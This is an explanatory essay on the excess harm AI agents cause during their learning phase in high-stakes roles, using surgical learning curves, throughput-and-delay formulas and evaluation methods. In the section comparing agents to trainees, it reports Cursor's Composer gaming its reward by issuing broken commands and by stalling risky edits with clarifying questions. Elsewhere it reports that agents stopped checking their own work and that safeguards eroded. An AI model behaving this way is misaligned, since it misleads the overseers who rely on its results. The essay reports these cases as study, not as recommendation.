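# Managing the costly learning phase of AI agents in high-stakes roles

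## What the learning phase is and why it causes harm

A surgeon learning a new operation tends to get worse results with the first patients than with later ones. The early operations take longer, and some patients suffer complications that the same surgeon would avoid a year later. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps by taking actions such as sending orders or editing files, can begin a job with a similar lack of experience. In its first weeks, an agent renewing a clinic's prescriptions doesn't yet know which doctor expects a phone call before any change of dose, and an agent running a small shop, as a Claude model did in Anthropic's Project Vend, doesn't yet know which supplier delivers late. While the surgeon and the agent are still learning, their mistakes harm other people.

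The *learning phase* is the period in which an agent's results in a role still improve with experience of that role. A graph of those results against the number of cases done is a *learning curve*. A *live case* is a piece of real work whose outcome affects real people or property, unlike an exercise or a simulation. *Excess harm* is harm above what a practised performer would have caused on the same cases. Write aᵢ for the harm to expect when the learner handles case i, and bᵢ for the harm to expect from a practised performer on that case. Over n cases the excess harm is

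(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₙ − bₙ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of experienced surgeons' patients have complications, compared with 7% of a newcomer's first 50 patients, and that the cases are equally difficult. The newcomer's 50 patients would have 3.5 complications on average. Experienced surgeons would average 2 with the same patients, so 1.5 are excess. The cases need to be equally difficult because a beginner who gets only easy patients can look better than an expert who gets the hard ones.

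A learning phase, by definition, also requires that the agent's results improve. If they stay flat, its errors reflect its ordinary standard, and a hospital that tolerates them in the hope of later skill gets nothing in return. As recently as mid-2026, it was a serious possibility that agents would not improve with practice. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), leading models played an obscure card-driven game up to thirty times, with notes to carry lessons forward, and showed very little sign of learning. Newer models do better. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting with eight practice games than with none, and other leading models gained two or three. A board game is very different from hospital work, but the result makes it reasonable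 to expect some agents to get better at a job by doing it.

### How an agent improves after deployment

An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, and learning can change either or both. The model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training sets. The harness gives the model instructions and notes and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) represents the agent after n updates as a pair (θₙ, sₙ), where θₙ is the weights and sₙ is the state of the harness. An update uses new experience to turn that pair into (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁). Making lasting changes of this kind during deployment is called *continual learning*.

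An AI agent can learn in six ways. The developer can retrain the model between versions, or live use can change the model's weights directly. The agent can keep more of its past work in its context, the text the model can read as it works. It can also store memories elsewhere and look them up. People or programs can rewrite its instructions, and it can acquire new tools. As of late 2026, all of these are in ordinary use except changing the weights through live use, which remains mainly a research subject.

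Much of the improvement so far has come from retraining between versions. When Epoch AI reported flat scores in July 2026, newer models were somewhat better at the game than those of a year before, but only because their starting scores were higher. The user's feedback plays no direct part. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, praise during a chat does not change a deployed model's weights. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) observed that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) likewise classes weight changes after deployment as research, and learning through context and memory as already widespread.

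The coding company Cursor is a partial exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that starts with billions of tokens of text from users' sessions with the company's model, Composer. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, the company uses these to adjust the model's weights, and tests check the new version for serious regressions before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often with the new version than with the previous one. These were live users, though usually little was at stake in any single edit. All of Cursor's customers share the one updated model, so this is closer to very fast retraining than to an agent learning how one office works.

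Context is the quickest way for an agent to learn, since a lesson from one task is available on the next without any training. An experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job that no longer fit in the context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured how much agents gain from context and how much more they gain from weight changes. Their agent, built on a model with nine billion parameters, worked through 109 tasks in four settings, such as bug reports for one code library and faulty queries to one database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its past attempts in context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement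 learning, which shifts the weights toward attempts that scored above their group's average, raised it to 51.6%.

Nearly all the benefit came from learning through context, the cheaper method. But the agent that learned this way often stopped inspecting the task in hand and checking its own work, which could harm patients in a pharmacy. Reinforcement learning helped restore the checks, but it relied on sixteen parallel attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment, which isn't possible when treating a real patient.

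Stored memories last longer than context. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announced a public beta in which agents keep what they learn in files, with a log of which agent wrote what and a way to return to an earlier version. The retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with it, but the figure comes with no explanation of how the company counted them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) give far more detail in *Learning on the Job*, though they too sell the memory system they tested. Their agent served simulated bank customers whose requests depended on rules spread across about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded or, in another arm of the experiment, was shown the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. It then wrote down a rule for next time. Over four passes through 97 tasks, success-or-failure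 feedback alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The passes repeated the same tasks, so the gains apply to work that recurs in nearly the same form, which describes repeat prescriptions better than diagnosis.

Operators have always rewritten agents' instructions by hand, and software has begun to do it for them. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) covers a tool, still in preview in November 2026, that uses records of live work to propose changes to an agent's instructions, skills and underlying model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) uses "skills" to mean reusable procedures packaged so that the model can call on them. Some agents also write their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an evaluation built on puzzle games whose rules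 the player has to discover. In one trial, the model met a maze with guards and wrote a program to find paths. It later added programs for combat and for moving patrols.

### Three sources of early error

An agent that makes mistakes in its first weeks may lack skill or local knowledge, or may have unsuitable tools or procedures. Likewise, a surgeon new to a hospital may have poor technique, not know where the staff keep the blood, or work with a theatre team that has never done the operation. These causes can produce errors that look much alike but need very different remedies.

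An agent is missing skill when it has the information it needs and still does the job badly. In July 2026 Epoch AI gave its game-playing agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by between 2 and 3.5 objectives out of 21, which left them far below that player's 20. Much of the shortfall came from fatigue, a penalty that builds up during the game. Two of the leading models took on 2.1 points of it per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so some of the shortfall was due to missing knowledge. The remedy for missing skill is practice or a better model.

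General ability cannot give an agent local knowledge in advance. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent answers 40 questions from an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The tables have disguised names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. To separate learning from prior ability, each system answers every question twice, once with its history and once from a fresh start, and only the difference counts. The best system tested, on models from spring 2026, achieved about a quarter of the improvement possible. It simply kept its whole history in context, and did better than systems built specially to manage memory. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. A proper handover helps, with the right documents, quick corrections from people who know the place,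 and a period of watching real cases before deciding any.

According to Tablan and colleagues, leading models solved around 25% of the banking tasks when they had to search the policies themselves, and the best solved about 40% when given the right documents. Difficulty finding the rules therefore accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. The remaining failures, well over half of all attempts, must have another cause, and a better briefing would not prevent them.

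Sometimes an agent's errors come from its harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games with two kinds of harness. The plain one carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, while the other preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. At the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the plain harness and 98.6% with the other. An operator who saw only the lower score and gave the model more practice would have been fixing the wrong problem. Operators can avoid this mistake by rerunning the same recorded cases with one change at a time, first adding the missing document, then changing the harness, then trying another model, to see which change removes the error.

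### Where the human trainee is a good model

An AI agent in its learning phase is in much the same position as a trainee. Its results improve with cases and feedback, its supervisor has to judge its competence from a limited sample of work, and the harm falls on third parties. Both can also learn bad lessons. Jackson and colleagues at first left invalid commands out of Composer's training data, and the model learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. A surgical department that counts only the operations it performs gives its trainees a similar reason to turn difficult patients away.

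Unlike human trainees, AI agents can be copied. A hospital that needs 200 surgeons has to train 200 people, each with a first case. An operator who needs 200 agents can train one and copy it, which spreads the harm of one learning phase over much more work. However, the copies repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 200 surgeons or agents each handle one similar case, with a 2% chance of a serious error. The expected number of errors is four whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, as they roughly are among people who trained in different places, the total will seldom exceed eight. If either all 200 share one flaw or none has it, there is a 98% chance of no errors and a 2% chance of 200. Real copies fall somewhere in between, since their cases differ and the same model does not always give the same answer. Still, a first month without serious errors is weaker evidence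 of safety for 200 copies than for 200 people.

Agents can also share lessons in ways that human colleagues cannot. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and pools what many agents have learned. One model can also use another's memories. When Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large read the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated, its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about 7 points from Mistral Large's rules. Unsuitable lessons spread in the same way. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose rule for one type of bug ends up, through shared memory, in its instructions for unrelated repairs.

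An agent's learning is easier to measure than a person's because the agent's work is easy to repeat. Epoch AI could run a model with practice games and again without them, and compare the results. Its human players could not forget what they had learned, so it had to compare their last games with their first.

A surgeon's hundred good operations are evidence of how well the same surgeon will do the next one. But a developer can change an AI agent's underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name. Some of the record that earned the agent its freedom is then about the earlier model. This is one reason why the safety effects of continual learning need separate checks.

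An operator who puts an agent into a high-stakes role has eight tasks, roughly in this order. The operator first has to *estimate* how much harm the learning phase will cause. The agent should then *practise* away from live cases as far as it can, though some argue that competence requires work on live cases. The operator has to *allocate* the early live cases, giving the people they affect a say, *supervise* the agent's work on them and *limit* what it may try. As evidence accumulates, the operator can *promote* the agent to wider permissions in stages, but must *monitor* results and withdraw permissions if results worsen. Finally, the operator has to *update* the agent, which can restart part of the learning phase.

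## Estimating how much harm the learning phase will cause

An operator can roughly estimate the harm before the agent takes its first live case. For a human learner, the estimate requires three numbers: the initial failure rate, how quickly it falls, and where it levels off. For an AI agent, the operator needs two more, which often matter most: how many cases the agent handles each day and how long it takes to learn each outcome.

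### The shape of a learning curve

A simple formula for a learning curve is

p(n) = p_end + (p_start − p_end) exp(−n/k).

Here p(n) is the chance of failure for a learner who has done n cases. The failure rate starts at p_start and levels off at p_end, the *plateau*. The number k sets how quickly the rate falls. About 37% of the gap between start and plateau remains after k cases, and about 5% after 3k.

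Suppose a surgeon's failure rate falls from 6% to 2%, with k = 100, and that practised surgeons also fail 2% of the time. Adding up the excess over the first N cases gives approximately

(p_start − p_end) × k × (1 − exp(−N/k)).

For 300 cases this is 0.04 × 100 × 0.95, or about 3.8 excess failures, on top of the 6 that a practised surgeon would have had. About 2.5 of these excess failures occur in the first 100 cases. The excess never passes 4, however long the surgeon works. But a surgeon who levels off at a 3% failure rate instead of 2% causes one more excess failure per hundred patients for the rest of their career.

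The main alternative to this formula is the power law, p(n) = p_end + (p_start − p_end)(n + 1)^(−c). On the exponential curve, each case closes the same share of the remaining gap, about 1% when k = 100. On a power-law curve, that share shrinks with experience, so improvement is fast at first and then continues slowly for a long time. With c = 0.5 and the same start and plateau, the surgeon would cause about 1.3 excess failures in the first 300 cases but 7.9 in the first 10,000, and the total would keep growing without limit.

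Psychologists long favoured the power law to describe how practice makes people faster. According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2023), the power law was an artefact of averaging people who learn at different speeds. Each person's response times follow something closer to an exponential, but in the average the quick learners produce a steep early drop and the slow ones a long tail. In most of the tasks examined, an exponential with a delay before the improvement fitted best. These results may not carry over to surgery, where the data seldom show which curve fits best. *Statistical assessment of the learning curves of health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2001) compared several curves on records of three kinds of operation and found none significantly better than the others. The choice of curve makes little difference within the range of the data,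 but it matters when someone extends the curve to 10,000 cases, which few surgeons ever reach and an agent can reach in a day.

### Throughput and delay

Suppose an AI agent that renews 10,000 prescriptions a day has the same learning curve as the surgeon, and it takes 30 days to find out whether a patient came to harm. The agent can't learn from outcomes that nobody knows yet, so it handles 300,000 cases at its starting failure rate of 6% before the first outcomes arrive. If it knew each outcome immediately, it should be almost fully trained in under an hour. The delay instead leads to 18,000 failures, which is 12,000 more than the 6,000 expected from a practised performer.

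The general rule is short. If the agent handles r cases a day, and the first lesson arrives after d days, then r × d cases go by before the agent can improve. Each carries an excess risk of e = p_start − p_end. So

excess failures before the first lesson = r × d × e,

or throughput times delay times excess rate. The learning speed k doesn't appear in it. Once outcomes begin to arrive, an agent that learns from each of them as the surgeon does will cause only about 4 more excess failures. An engineer who made this agent learn ten times faster would prevent three or four failures in total, and one who shortened the delay by a single day would prevent 400.

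The delay runs from the agent's action until its behaviour changes, so it includes the time for harm to appear, for someone to report it, and for engineers to find the cause, test a correction and release it. If a correction removes only part of the problem, the operator has to wait again for evidence about the rest. When each round leaves a fraction q of the excess rate, the total is r × d × e / (1 − q), so corrections that each halve the excess would double the total from 12,000 to 24,000.

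The same rule applies to human learners, but they handle far fewer cases. A surgeon who does two operations a week treats about nine patients in 30 days, so an excess failure rate of 4 percentage points means about a third of an extra failure. Surgeons also notice many mistakes immediately, because the patient bleeds. An agent's errors also vary in how quickly people notice them. A pharmacist may spot an impossible dose within minutes, while kidney damage from a bad combination of drugs can take weeks to show. The operator should apply the rule to each kind of error separately and add up the results. A rare error that stays hidden for a month may do much more harm than frequent errors that are easy to see.

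The excess failure rate, e, is the least certain number because the operator has to guess it from practice cases. A range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. If e is between 0.5 and 4 percentage points, this agent's first month could cause between 1,500 and 12,000 excess failures.

### Learning curves in surgery

*The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco et al., 2007) is one of the largest studies of a surgical learning curve. It covers 72 surgeons who removed the prostates of 7,765 patients at four American academic medical centres. The study estimated how the risk of recurrence changed with the number of these operations the surgeon had already done, adjusting for the severity of the cancer. The predicted chance of recurrence within five years, judged by a rising blood marker, was 17.9% when the surgeon had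 done 10 and 10.7% when the surgeon had done 250, a difference of 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 10.1). The curve began to level off only after about 250 operations. If the risk fell in a straight line between those two points, the 240 patients in between would have about nine more recurrences than if surgeons with 250 prior operations had treated them, or fewer if the risk fell fastest at the start.

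Nobody assigned these patients to surgeons at random, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. There is good reason to think technique explains much of it. *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* (Vickers and Cronin, 2010) reports that the most experienced surgeons cured nearly all patients whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate.

Five-year results come too late for a surgeon to learn much from them. A surgeon who does 50 operations a year gets the first result around the 250th patient. A pathologist can check much sooner whether cancer reaches the edge of the removed tissue, but Vickers and Cronin found that a surgeon's record on this test was a poor guide to the surgeon's recurrence rate. Similarly, if an operator trains an agent on a same-day substitute for a 30-day outcome, the agent may get better at the substitute without improving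 outcomes for patients.

The choice of outcome also affects how long learning seems to take. For robotic removal of the womb (hysterectomy), earlier studies estimated a learning curve of 20 to 50 cases, based on when operating times stabilized. In *Identify your learning curve for robotic hysterectomy*, Woelk and Gebhart (2013) used complications instead and estimated about 91 cases. The data came from 325 operations at the Mayo Clinic, which *The learning curve of robotic hysterectomy* (2013) describes in more detail. Over three years, operating time fell from 3.5 to 2.7 hours and the share of patients who stayed longer than a day fell from 49.2% to 14.7%, but complications did not fall significantly.

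The figure of 91 cases is a calculated average that reflects how long it takes to demonstrate competence by counting rare events. It is little evidence of when the surgeons became competent. Woelk and Gebhart followed two surgeons with a CUSUM chart, a running score of successes and failures. A surgeon passed once the complications during surgery fitted a rate of 5.7%, typical of conventional abdominal surgery, much better than they fitted twice that rate. One surgeon passed after 96 cases, and the other had not passed after 76. A standard sequential test with these two rates, and a 10% allowance for error in each direction, needs about 91 cases on average to reach a result even for a surgeon whose rate is 5.7% from the first patient. When Woelk and Gebhart also counted complications in the six weeks after surgery, which are far more common, the calculated average was 44 and the two surgeons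 passed after 21 and 14 cases.

Researchers often use operating time because it is easy to record and available for every case. Ramsay and colleagues call it a weak substitute for skill, since a surgeon who hurries may cause more complications. *Risk-Adjusted learning curve assessment using comparative probability metrics* (Ahmadi Nadi, Steiner and Stevens, 2025) defends its use because longer operations tend to have worse results. Both may be right, but a learner's speed and safety need not improve together. *Learning curve of robot-assisted laparoscopic sacrocolpo(recto)pexy* (van Zanten, Schraffordt Koops and colleagues, 2019) found that in robot-assisted prolapse surgery, operating time stabilised after 24 to 29 cases, while proficiency took 78. An operator who sees an agent finish its tasks faster each week should likewise be cautious about concluding that it is becoming safer.

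### What distorts a curve

Much of the literature on surgical learning is statistically crude. Of the 272 studies that Ramsay and colleagues reviewed, 60% split a series of cases into consecutive parts, such as halves, and compared them. Only 14% attempted a more formal analysis. Most studies covered a single surgeon or institution. Simple comparisons of early and late results can mislead in several ways, all of which can also arise with AI agents' records.

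A change in *case mix*, the spread of easy and hard cases, can hide an agent's learning. For example, an agent might at first fail on 4% of routine prescriptions and 12% of complicated ones, and later on 3% and 9%. Although it has improved at both, its overall failure rate rises from 4.8% to 6% if the clinic grows more confident in it and raises the share of complicated cases from a tenth to a half. *Risk adjustment* corrects for recorded differences in how difficult the cases were. A randomised comparison with the existing way of working also accounts for unrecorded differences, because both groups receive the same changing mix.

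Improvements in the surroundings can look like learning. During the years that Vickers and colleagues studied, screening led doctors to find prostate cancers earlier, so later patients would have done better whoever operated. The result held when they looked only at patients treated after 1995, when this shift was largely over. The theatre team may also be learning, not just the surgeon. With an AI agent, the most likely confounder is a new model or a better search tool introduced partway through the learning phase. The operator can rule this out by comparing the agent with a fresh copy of the current version on the same cases.

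Average performance can improve because weak performers drop out, even if no individual gets better. If poor surgeons give up an operation after 40 cases, only the better ones contribute to the later part of the learning curve. Vickers and Cronin describe how the team checked for this by repeating the analysis with only the surgeons who did at least 100 operations in total. An operator who tries ten configurations of an agent and shuts down the worst six will see a similarly misleading improvement in the average of those still running.

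Some learning curves are drawn from different people at different stages of experience, not from the same people over time. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* (Duclos, Carty and colleagues, 2012) covers one year of thyroid operations by 19 surgeons who were between one and eight years into practice. On its fitted curve, the rate of damage to the nerve that moves the vocal cords falls from 15.7% to 3.3% with experience, but part of that fall may come from differences between the surgeons.

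Averages also hide learners who never become competent. If eight of ten learners go from a 6% failure rate to 2% and the other two stay at 6%, the average settles at 2.8%, which looks acceptable. Vickers and Cronin report a real case in which surgeons without fellowship training (specialised training after residency) began with recurrence rates similar to those of their fellowship-trained colleagues but then failed to improve. Woelk and Gebhart also warn that some surgeons may never become proficient. The only way to detect such learners is to draw a separate curve for each one, and for each copy of an agent that keeps its own memory.

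Even individual curves need to be judged against an outside standard. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues criticise a common chart that plots the running total of the differences between each operating time and the surgeon's own average. Because those differences always sum to zero, the line for any surgeon who starts slowly will climb, peak and come back down. The peak may not mark the end of learning, since the line would look the same for a surgeon who improved from very bad to bad.

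Duclos and colleagues compared surgeons' results with what was normal for their experience. A surgeon with about 200 earlier thyroid operations did better than expected, and one with about 2,000 did worse. Charts that adjusted only for differences between patients had shown the opposite. Adjusting for experience helps identify who needs more teaching, but it's the wrong basis for deciding who may work alone, because a surgeon can do well for their experience and still damage patients' nerves more often than a veteran does.

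### What is known about agents' curves

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from short experiments with simulated work, such as Epoch AI's board-game tests and the banking tasks of Tablan and colleagues. Agents can evidently learn from a few hundred attempts or fewer, at least when the tasks recur.

These results are hard to turn into values for the formula. Epoch AI's scores without practice and after eight games give only two points on the learning curve, and many curves pass through both. The agent may have reached its plateau by the third game, or it may still have been improving quickly at the eighth. An operator who wants a usable curve has to record results after every batch of cases. The curve will also go out of date when the model changes. Epoch AI saw almost no learning in July 2026 but clear gains with newer models by October.

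An operator also cannot assume that an agent will stay on its plateau. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe several ways an agent can get worse as it gains experience. Accuracy can fall as the context grows long, skill in one area can grow at the expense of another, and safeguards against harmful requests can erode. They also note that copies of the same system diverge as they meet different users, so one copy's learning curve may poorly predict another's. The exponential formula accounts for none of this, so an estimate that covers a year of work should include some allowance for harm from later deterioration, though nobody yet has good figures for how large it should be.

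The agent's starting level is also uncertain, and a good record in a neighbouring job may not help. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a review, describes a study in which surgeons doing keyhole prostate removal had recurrence rates 12.3 percentage points higher if they had previously done the open operation. In another study in the review, surgeons used to the open operation needed 700 cases to get past the learning curve for complications, compared with 250 for the others. Old habits may explain this, though the groups may have differed in other ways. An agent that remembers another hospital's rules could do worse than one with no memories, so the operator should measure its starting level in the new place.

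### Starting early or waiting

Delaying an agent's deployment also harms people if the existing way of working is harmful and the agent would eventually do better. The best-known attempt to estimate this harm is a 2017 model of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research organisation. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises it. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't arrive until 2040. By 2070, the early cars save 1.1 million American lives and the late ones save 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and an early start saved more lives in the long term in all of them.

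The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The cars are safer than people on the day they go on sale, so there is no initial period in which they do more harm than the drivers they replace. They improve by driving on public roads, which makes waiting expensive. Kalra also acknowledged that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right moment probably lay somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company. RAND disclosed this and stated that it had no influence on the work.)

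Kalra and Groves had no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that showing how reliably cars avoid deaths and injuries would take test drives totalling hundreds of millions of miles, or for some measures hundreds of billions. Waymo's robotaxis have now driven enough to settle part of the question. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that they had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, and that the company calculates they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the percentage in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), that implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

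A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Waymo has not driven far enough for a firm comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's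 whole distance.

Waymo's record supports the view that waiting for perfect self-driving cars would have led to more injuries, since its imperfect cars already prevent some. The record is weaker support for releasing a system that is barely better than people, because Waymo's measured advantage is far larger than 10%. It has little bearing on an agent that starts out worse than the people it replaces.

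For such an agent, the throughput rule allows a direct comparison. Suppose the clinic's staff fail on 2% of renewals, and the agent fails on 6% for the first 30 days and 1% after that. At 10,000 cases a day, the agent causes 12,000 more failures than the staff would have in the first month, then prevents 100 a day, so it takes another 120 days to offset the extra failures. The clinic could avoid most of them by giving the agent only 100 cases a day in the first month and leaving the rest to the staff. The agent would then cause 120 extra failures, and the first outcomes would arrive on the same day as at full volume. With k = 100, the 3,000 cases from that month are ample to learn from. The other 297,000 cases would have added 11,880 failures and very little knowledge.

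Higher volume can reveal rarer errors. An error that occurs once in 50,000 cases will probably not appear among 3,000, so the operator will have to check for it again as volume grows. But if most of the improvement comes from the developer's next model, as it often has so far, the operator can get that improvement by waiting, without running any live cases. The RAND argument is strongest where a system already beats the existing service and can improve only through use.

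Whatever the operator decides, it has to measure results from the first cases. Ramsay and colleagues say that enthusiasts for a new operation resist a rigorous trial at the start because the surgeons are still learning and the comparison would be unfair. By the time results have settled, the same people are convinced that the operation works and consider a trial unethical. Ramsay and colleagues recommend randomising patients as soon as it is safe and continuing well after results level off. The trial can then estimate separately how much harm introducing the operation causes and how good the operation is once surgeons have learned it. A clinic could do the same by choosing the agent's 100 daily cases at random from those suitable for it, and comparing them with similar cases that the staff handle.

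## Moving practice away from live cases

An operator can avoid some of this harm by letting the agent make its early mistakes where they hurt nobody. The agent can practise in a simulation, work through records of past cases, sit an exam, or make decisions alongside a human, with only the human's decisions taking effect. These methods are listed roughly from least to most like live work, but none fully reproduces it.

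### Simulation

Surgical trials give the clearest evidence that skill gained in a simulator carries over to real patients. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 surgical residents at Yale to ordinary training with or without a simulator. The crude simulator showed a sphere inside a box, which the resident had to position with one instrument and burn with another. Those given the simulator practised until they met a standard set by experienced surgeons with both hands twice in a row, which took three to eight sessions of about an hour. All 16 residents then took part in a real keyhole gallbladder removal with a senior surgeon who did not know which of them had used the simulator. Two reviewers, who also did not know, watched videos of the stage in which the resident separates the gallbladder from the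 liver and checked each minute for eight kinds of error.

The simulator group averaged 1.19 errors per operation, and the group without simulator training averaged 7.38. These errors were departures from good technique, and about 30% of those in the second group were minutes without progress. All six recorded takeovers by the senior surgeon also happened in that group. The simulator group was 29% faster, but with so few residents this difference could easily be due to chance. Seymour and colleagues did not examine whether the patients fared any worse.

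Later trials mostly agree, with some exceptions. Humm, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance*, reviewed 18 randomised trials of virtual-reality training for the same operation. Compared with no extra training, it shortened the task by about eight minutes and improved scores on one standard rating of surgical technique, but not clearly on a second. Simulator-trained participants did better in five of the six trials that made this comparison on real patients. But in a trial that used pig organs, trainees who had not used the simulator did better. That simulator, unlike Yale's, imitated the feel of tissue, and Humm and colleagues suggest that artificial touch may hinder beginners. They also found no significant advantage for virtual reality over simpler practice equipment, such as a box fitted with real instruments.

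Few trials of simulation training have measured its effects on patients. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* pooled 30 trials with 1,247 participants and found a large gain in skill, but only three of the trials reported patient outcomes.

An AI agent can practise far more than a resident, renewing a million imaginary prescriptions before it handles a real one. Developers already use simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench to test how agents manage money and stock. But more practice also gives the agent more chances to learn whatever the simulator gets wrong. If the simulated patients always list their medicines correctly, for example, the agent may learn not to check the list. An operator can look for such habits by testing the agent on real records or in a simulator built by a different team.

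### Past cases and logged decisions

Medical records describe real patients with all their oddities. The simplest way to use them is to show the agent old cases, hide what the clinician decided, and count how often the two agree. This is quick, but the agent loses marks whenever it is right and the clinician was wrong. The record also contains only what the clinician gathered. If the agent orders a blood test that the clinician did not, there is no result to give it.

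*Off-policy evaluation* uses the same records to estimate how patients would have fared if the agent had made the decisions. *AI as an intervention*, which treats medical AI as something that should improve patients' outcomes, recommends this method, together with silent trials, before an expensive randomised trial. The idea is to give each past case more weight if the agent would have chosen the recorded action more often than clinicians did, and less weight if it would have chosen it less often. For case i, let hᵢ be the probability that clinicians choose the recorded action for such a patient, and gᵢ the probability that the agent does. Let yᵢ be 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate of harm under the agent is

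[(g₁/h₁)y₁ + (g₂/h₂)y₂ + … + (gₙ/hₙ)yₙ] / n.

Suppose doctors treated 1,000 similar patients, giving 800 drug A and 200 drug B. Drug A harmed 40 patients (5%) and drug B harmed 4 (2%). To estimate the harm rate for an agent that would choose each drug half the time, an evaluator would weight each drug A case by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each drug B case by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted total is 40 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5 = 35 harmed patients per 1,000, or 3.5%, which is the correct rate for an even split between a 5% risk and a 2% risk.

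Now suppose the agent would choose drug A 40% of the time, drug B 40% of the time, and drug C, which no doctor in the records ever prescribed, the remaining 20%. The weights become 0.5 and 2, and the estimate falls to 2.8%. The agent looks safer only because the formula counts its drug C patients as unharmed. If drug C harms 30% of the patients who take it, the true rate is 8.8%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. It gives 3.5%, because it assumes that drug C is as safe as the agent's other choices. No reweighting can fix this, because the records contain nothing about drug C.

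The method becomes unreliable well before that extreme. If one doctor in a thousand had chosen drug C and the agent always would, a single patient would have a weight of 1,000 and determine the whole estimate. Long tasks make such weights common. If clinicians would take the agent's preferred action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,000 would match the agent's choices throughout. The method can also be wrong about common actions if doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices. If they gave drug A to patients who looked frail, the drug will appear more dangerous than it is.

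An operator should therefore begin by counting how many of the agent's choices have a reasonable number of precedents. The estimate is useful for those choices. The rest, which may include the agent's worst mistakes and its best ideas, need another kind of evidence.

### Entry examinations

Doctors have to pass examinations, which do not cover every possible patient, before they practise independently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering something similar for medical products built on generative AI. In August 2026 it invited comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy and is not guidance. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

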